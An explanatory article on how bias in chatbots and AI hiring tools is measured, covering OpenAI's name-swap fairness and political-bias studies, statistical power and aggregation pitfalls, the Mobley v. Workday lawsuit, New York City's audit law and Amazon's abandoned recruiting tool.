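To show that a chatbot gives male nurses worse staff profiles than it gives female nurses, a researcher would need to collect the replies that nurses get from the public version, with its hidden instructions, and compare men and women who made similar requests. Outsiders rarely have access to all of this, so the largest studies come from the companies that run the chatbots.

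### Real requests with changed names

ChatGPT can remember a user's name, and in 2024 it had access to the name in about 15% of chats. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) used OpenAI's logs to test whether the name changes the answers. They took 1.1 million English prompts that paying users had written in late 2023 and early January 2024, and had OpenAI's models answer the same prompts as if they came from people with different names, such as Melissa and Anthony. They used only the first message of each conversation, because a different first answer might have led the user to write something else next.

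The prompts were real, but the researchers assigned the names and generated new answers. The study therefore estimates how changing the name would affect answers to ordinary requests, which is slightly different from recording the answers users received.

The researchers gave another model, GPT-4o, each request with a pair of answers and used it to judge whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype. They hid which answer belonged to which name because, when the names were included, GPT-4o labelled nearly every difference as harmful, even after they swapped the names.

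One user had asked for projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If ChatGPT chose between the two meanings at random for everyone, a quarter of the pairs would give teaching to the woman and engineering to the man. Another quarter would do the opposite. The researchers therefore subtracted one rate from the other:

net rate = P(the pair fits the stereotype) − P(the pair reverses it)

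A random choice gives a net rate of 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. Across randomly chosen prompts, the net rate for gender was below 0.1%. It was highest when users asked for a story, at over 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of the six models. The other five stayed below 1% on every kind of task. There were no significant differences in answer quality, such as accuracy, for either gender or race.

Harmful stereotypes in GPT-4o mini's responses were about twice as common when the user's name was in ChatGPT's automatic memory as when it was in a profile the user had filled in. OpenAI told the model that the profile was irrelevant to 99% of requests, which may explain the difference. A tester who used only the profile would have underestimated the model's bias when the name was in memory.

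Eloundou and colleagues also tested versions of four models from before the reinforcement learning stage of post-training. The finished models' rates were roughly 3 to 12 times lower on 19 sets of prompts, mostly tasks chosen because they had shown bias. Yahia and colleagues found that a preference for stereotyped sentences mostly survives post-training, but they did not test what the models write for users, so the two findings do not conflict.

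The study depends heavily on GPT-4o's ratings. To check them, the researchers had people rate a sample of answers to public prompts. For gender, GPT-4o's ratings had a correlation of 0.86 with people's average ratings. The correlation was 0.75 for comparisons of Asian and white names, 0.67 for black and white names, and only 0.34 for Hispanic and white names. The low rates of racial stereotypes are therefore less reliable than the rates for gender, especially for Hispanic users. Ratings by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made by another company, matched people's about as well on gender (0.85), so the gender results probably do not depend on OpenAI's use of its own model as the grader.

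Like the audits with paired résumés, the study misses bias linked to what people ask about or how they write, such as the dialect bias that Hofmann and colleagues found. OpenAI cannot share its users' prompts, so nobody outside the company can repeat the full study. But outsiders can apply the same method to two large public collections of chatbot conversations, because OpenAI published the instructions needed to imitate the profile feature.

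### Political bias in ChatGPT's traffic

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) estimates how often ChatGPT's answers to real users are politically biased. It defines five signs of bias: an answer dismisses the user's political view, amplifies it, presents political opinions as the model's own, covers only one side, or refuses a political question without good reason.

OpenAI first wrote roughly 500 test prompts on 100 topics, with five prompts per topic written from different political perspectives. GPT-5 thinking graded the answers from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. GPT-4o scored 0.107 and o3 scored 0.138, while the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier ones. The models showed little bias on neutral questions and more on emotionally charged ones, with the most on charged liberal prompts.

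OpenAI then applied the same method to a sample of production traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all answers showed any sign of political bias. This comes closer to measuring an operating bias than the test prompts do, because it covers ordinary use. However, OpenAI did not publish the sample size or the score at which an answer counted as biased. Even if the grader had found no biased answers, the sample would have needed about 30,000 answers to show with 95% confidence that the rate was below 0.01%.

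The rate is low partly because few people ask about politics, as OpenAI acknowledges. If 1% of all answers were about politics, a rate of 0.01% among all answers could mean 1% among the political ones. Someone who uses ChatGPT to argue about immigration would then see biased answers far more often than someone who uses it to fix spreadsheets.

People may also disagree with the grader. Andrew Hall, a political economist, and two colleagues found that users overwhelmingly perceive a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. A grader with the same slant as ChatGPT could miss that slant, or users could see a slant in a balanced answer that they dislike. A company cannot settle which is happening by reporting only its own model's ratings.

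Even an accurate rate of 0.01% can support opposite headlines. One in 10,000 across 100 million answers is

100,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 10,000 biased answers

Biased answers can be rare and still number in the thousands, so OpenAI and journalists should both report the rate and the total, and say which users received those answers.

### How many applicants a comparison needs

In hiring, the usual measure is the difference between two groups' selection rates. A small difference can easily be due to chance, so investigators need to know how many applicants it takes to detect one. A common approximation for the number in each group is

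n ≈ 16 p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the average selection rate and d is the difference to be detected. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of finding a difference of size d if it exists.

If employers select about 30% of applicants and the investigator wants to detect a gap of 2 percentage points, this gives

n ≈ 16 × 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.02² = 8,400 people per group

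Detecting a gap half as large would take four times as many applicants. An employer with 300 applicants in each group could reliably detect only a gap of about 11 percentage points, so it could report "no significant difference" despite a fairly large bias. A software company that serves thousands of employers could detect a gap of 2 points if it had the applicants' details. Among a million applicants from the disadvantaged group, that gap would mean 20,000 fewer people selected. Simulated résumé audits need fewer cases because the paired résumés are identical apart from the name.

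### What a gap can and cannot show

A gap in outcomes does not prove that the model is biased, even when chance cannot explain it. Suppose a tool selects half of the applicants for technician jobs and a tenth of those for receptionist jobs, regardless of sex:

| | Men applying | Men selected | Women applying | Women selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technician | 800 | 400 | 200 | 100 |
| Receptionist | 200 | 20 | 800 | 80 |
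| Total | 1,000 | 420 | 1,000 | 180 |

Overall, the tool selects 42% of the men and 18% of the women, a ratio of 0.43. That is far below the usual threshold of 0.8, even though men and women applying for the same job have the same chance of being selected. Comparing like cases would mean looking at each job separately and accounting for qualifications. It would also mean checking whether those qualifications are necessary for the job, because a needless requirement can itself be unfair.

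If a gap remains within each job, the tool may have caused it even if it didn't learn from prejudiced data. For example, if an employer advertised for a "recent graduate", a program that accurately matches résumés to the advertisement would rank many older applicants lower. Instructions, cut-off scores and recruiters' decisions can also produce a gap.

The absence of an overall gap is no more conclusive. Suppose the following four groups are equally large, and a tool selects these shares of each:

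| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| White applicants | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| Both | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Black and white applicants can be selected at the same rate, and so can men and women, even when black men and white women are selected half as often as black women and white men. Averages can also hide smaller differences in chatbots. In OpenAI's study of names, harmful gender stereotypes were most common for white-sounding names and least common for Asian-sounding ones.

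### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit can give outsiders access to records that a company would otherwise keep private. The best-known American case about AI in hiring is *Mobley v. Workday*. Workday sells software that employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's AI tools and was turned down for all of them (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026, citing Reuters). Some rejections allegedly came within hours. Four other people over 40 joined him and alleged that employers had rejected them almost every time without an interview, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*.

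In addition to their claim about the treatment of applicants, the plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces, which could reproduce those employers' biases. Workday disputes this and says that its tools assess qualifications and that its customers control how they sort and reject applicants.

The judge dismissed the claim that Workday intended to discriminate, but allowed the plaintiffs to argue "disparate impact", meaning that a seemingly neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group. The plaintiffs could prove disparate impact without showing that the training data reflected prejudice. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that in April 2025 President Trump directed two federal agencies that enforce civil rights law to stop relying on disparate impact. Private lawsuits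 have since become more important for such claims.

A hundred rejections in a row are weaker evidence of discrimination than they may seem. The plaintiffs cite testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had the same independent chance of success, about one in 2,700 people who applied 100 times would receive no offer. The real share would be higher, because some people's chances are much worse than others'. To show that age or race made a difference, the plaintiffs need to compare groups of applicants.

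The data for that comparison have been hard to get. In May 2026, a magistrate judge ruled on what Workday had to hand over during discovery, when each side can demand evidence from the other. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, explain that the results of Workday's own bias tests stayed confidential because its lawyers had selected the data for those tests and used the results to give legal advice. The judge also declined to make Workday produce its customers' data on applicants, because the plaintiffs had not shown that Workday controlled those data. Some customers had meanwhile told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for them.

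The judge ordered Workday to produce documents it had prepared for federal agencies about its workforce and its compliance with employment rules. Workday uses the same AI tools to hire its own staff, so these documents could show what it knew about possible disparities. They are a poor substitute for records of applicants' scores and outcomes at other employers.

In September 2026, the plaintiffs asked the court to let them sue on behalf of nationwide groups of applicants. Workday opposed this on 10 November. It also asked the court to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim, as Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports. Workday argues that for most of them there is no evidence that its AI scored or ranked their applications. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data from discovery do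 not include it, and declined to give an opinion on what caused the rejections.

Workday also compares employers that used the disputed features with employers that did not. The plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on at least one feature and from nearly 500 that had not. The data are badly suited to this comparison because people joined the lawsuit after being rejected, so they would report many rejections from both groups even if the features hurt older applicants' chances. A useful comparison would include successful applicants and test whether the gap between older and younger people is larger at employers that use the features.

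Workday also argues, more plausibly, that two different companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to use them and how to configure them. If so, one feature could disadvantage older applicants at one employer and have no effect at another. A single conclusion about "Workday's AI" could then be wrong for many customers.

Workday told the court that its system had processed about 1.1 billion rejections in the period at issue, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights. Even if its AI had wrongly caused only one in 10,000 of them, that would be 110,000 rejections. The court has not decided whether the AI wrongly caused any. A hearing on both of the November requests is set for 9 March 2027.

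### New York City's published audits

New York City tries to make such evidence public without a lawsuit. Under Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, employers may use certain automated hiring tools only if an audit within the past year has compared outcomes by sex and race, and they have published a summary of it. The audit reports an impact ratio for each group, which is its selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group.

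Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours searching for these summaries and found 116 audits published by early November 2024. The audits covered only about 2% of the Fortune 500. Employers have a lot of freedom to decide whether the law applies to their tools, so a missing audit does not prove that a company broke the law.

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, and none from comparisons by sex alone. In 41% of the result sets with a low ratio, a non-white group was disadvantaged compared with white applicants. The other cases showed no clear pattern.

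These ratios describe outcomes, so they have the same possible explanations as the gap between technicians and receptionists. The law lets auditors combine data from different jobs and employers, which makes such misleading totals more likely. An employer can therefore also publish an audit that contains little or none of its own data, even though its cut-off score may differ from those of the other employers.

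Missing information about applicants is an even more common problem. At least some applicants' race or sex was unknown in 83% of the audits. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could change each group's selection rate. If a of the group's known applicants applied, s of them were selected, and x applicants of unknown background might all belong to the group, then

s / (a + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (a + x)

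For example, if a tool selected 30 of 100 known black applicants and the background of another 50 applicants was unknown, the true selection rate for black applicants could be anywhere from 20% to 53%. When the researchers assumed that all applicants of unknown background belonged to one group, which they acknowledge is unlikely, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. When they instead assumed that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

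The law allows auditors to use test data when there are too few records of real applicants, and 16% of the audit reports used such data. One auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Such scores do not measure how the tool treats people, but they make it very likely that the tool will appear fair.

The required measure can also hide a disadvantage in real data. For tools that score applicants, auditors report how many in each group scored above the median, but many employers interview only the highest scorers. Suppose two equally large groups have bell-shaped score distributions with the same spread, and one group's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower. About 46% of the lower-scoring group and 54% of the other would score above the median, a ratio of 0.85. If an employer interviewed only the top 10% of all applicants, it would choose about 8.3% of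 the lower-scoring group and 11.7% of the other, a ratio of 0.70.

The law does not cover age or disability, so even a perfect audit under it could not test two of the main claims against Workday. Enforcement has also been poor. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 New York State's comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how complaints were handled and how accurately compliance was checked.

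### Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool

The common claim that Amazon's AI rejected women goes further than the original report. In October 2018, Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters described an experimental program that rated job applicants from one to five stars, citing five people familiar with the project. They said Amazon began work on it in 2014 and realised by 2015 that it was not rating applicants for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. It marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges.

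Amazon changed the program to treat those terms neutrally, but the program could still have disadvantaged women in other ways. It also often recommended unqualified people. Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

According to the sources, Amazon's recruiters looked at the program's recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the program to evaluate candidates. The report is good evidence that the program could produce biased ratings, but it does not show that any woman lost a job or an interview because of them. To show that, we would need records of who received which rating and what the recruiters did next.

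Reuters reported that the program had learned from résumés sent to Amazon over ten years, mostly by men. A male majority alone need not cause bias, though many people conclude that it did here. Suppose 9,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and a company hires 10% of each. The word "women's" on a résumé then gives no information about who was hired, so a program trained to predict hiring would not become more accurate by penalising it.

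The penalty could have arisen if Amazon had hired a smaller share of the women who applied than of the men. It could also have arisen if the program scored résumés higher for resembling those Amazon usually received. Words found mainly on women's résumés would then count against an applicant even if past recruiters had been fair. Telling these explanations apart would require the old résumés, the hiring decisions and a description of what the program was trained to predict.
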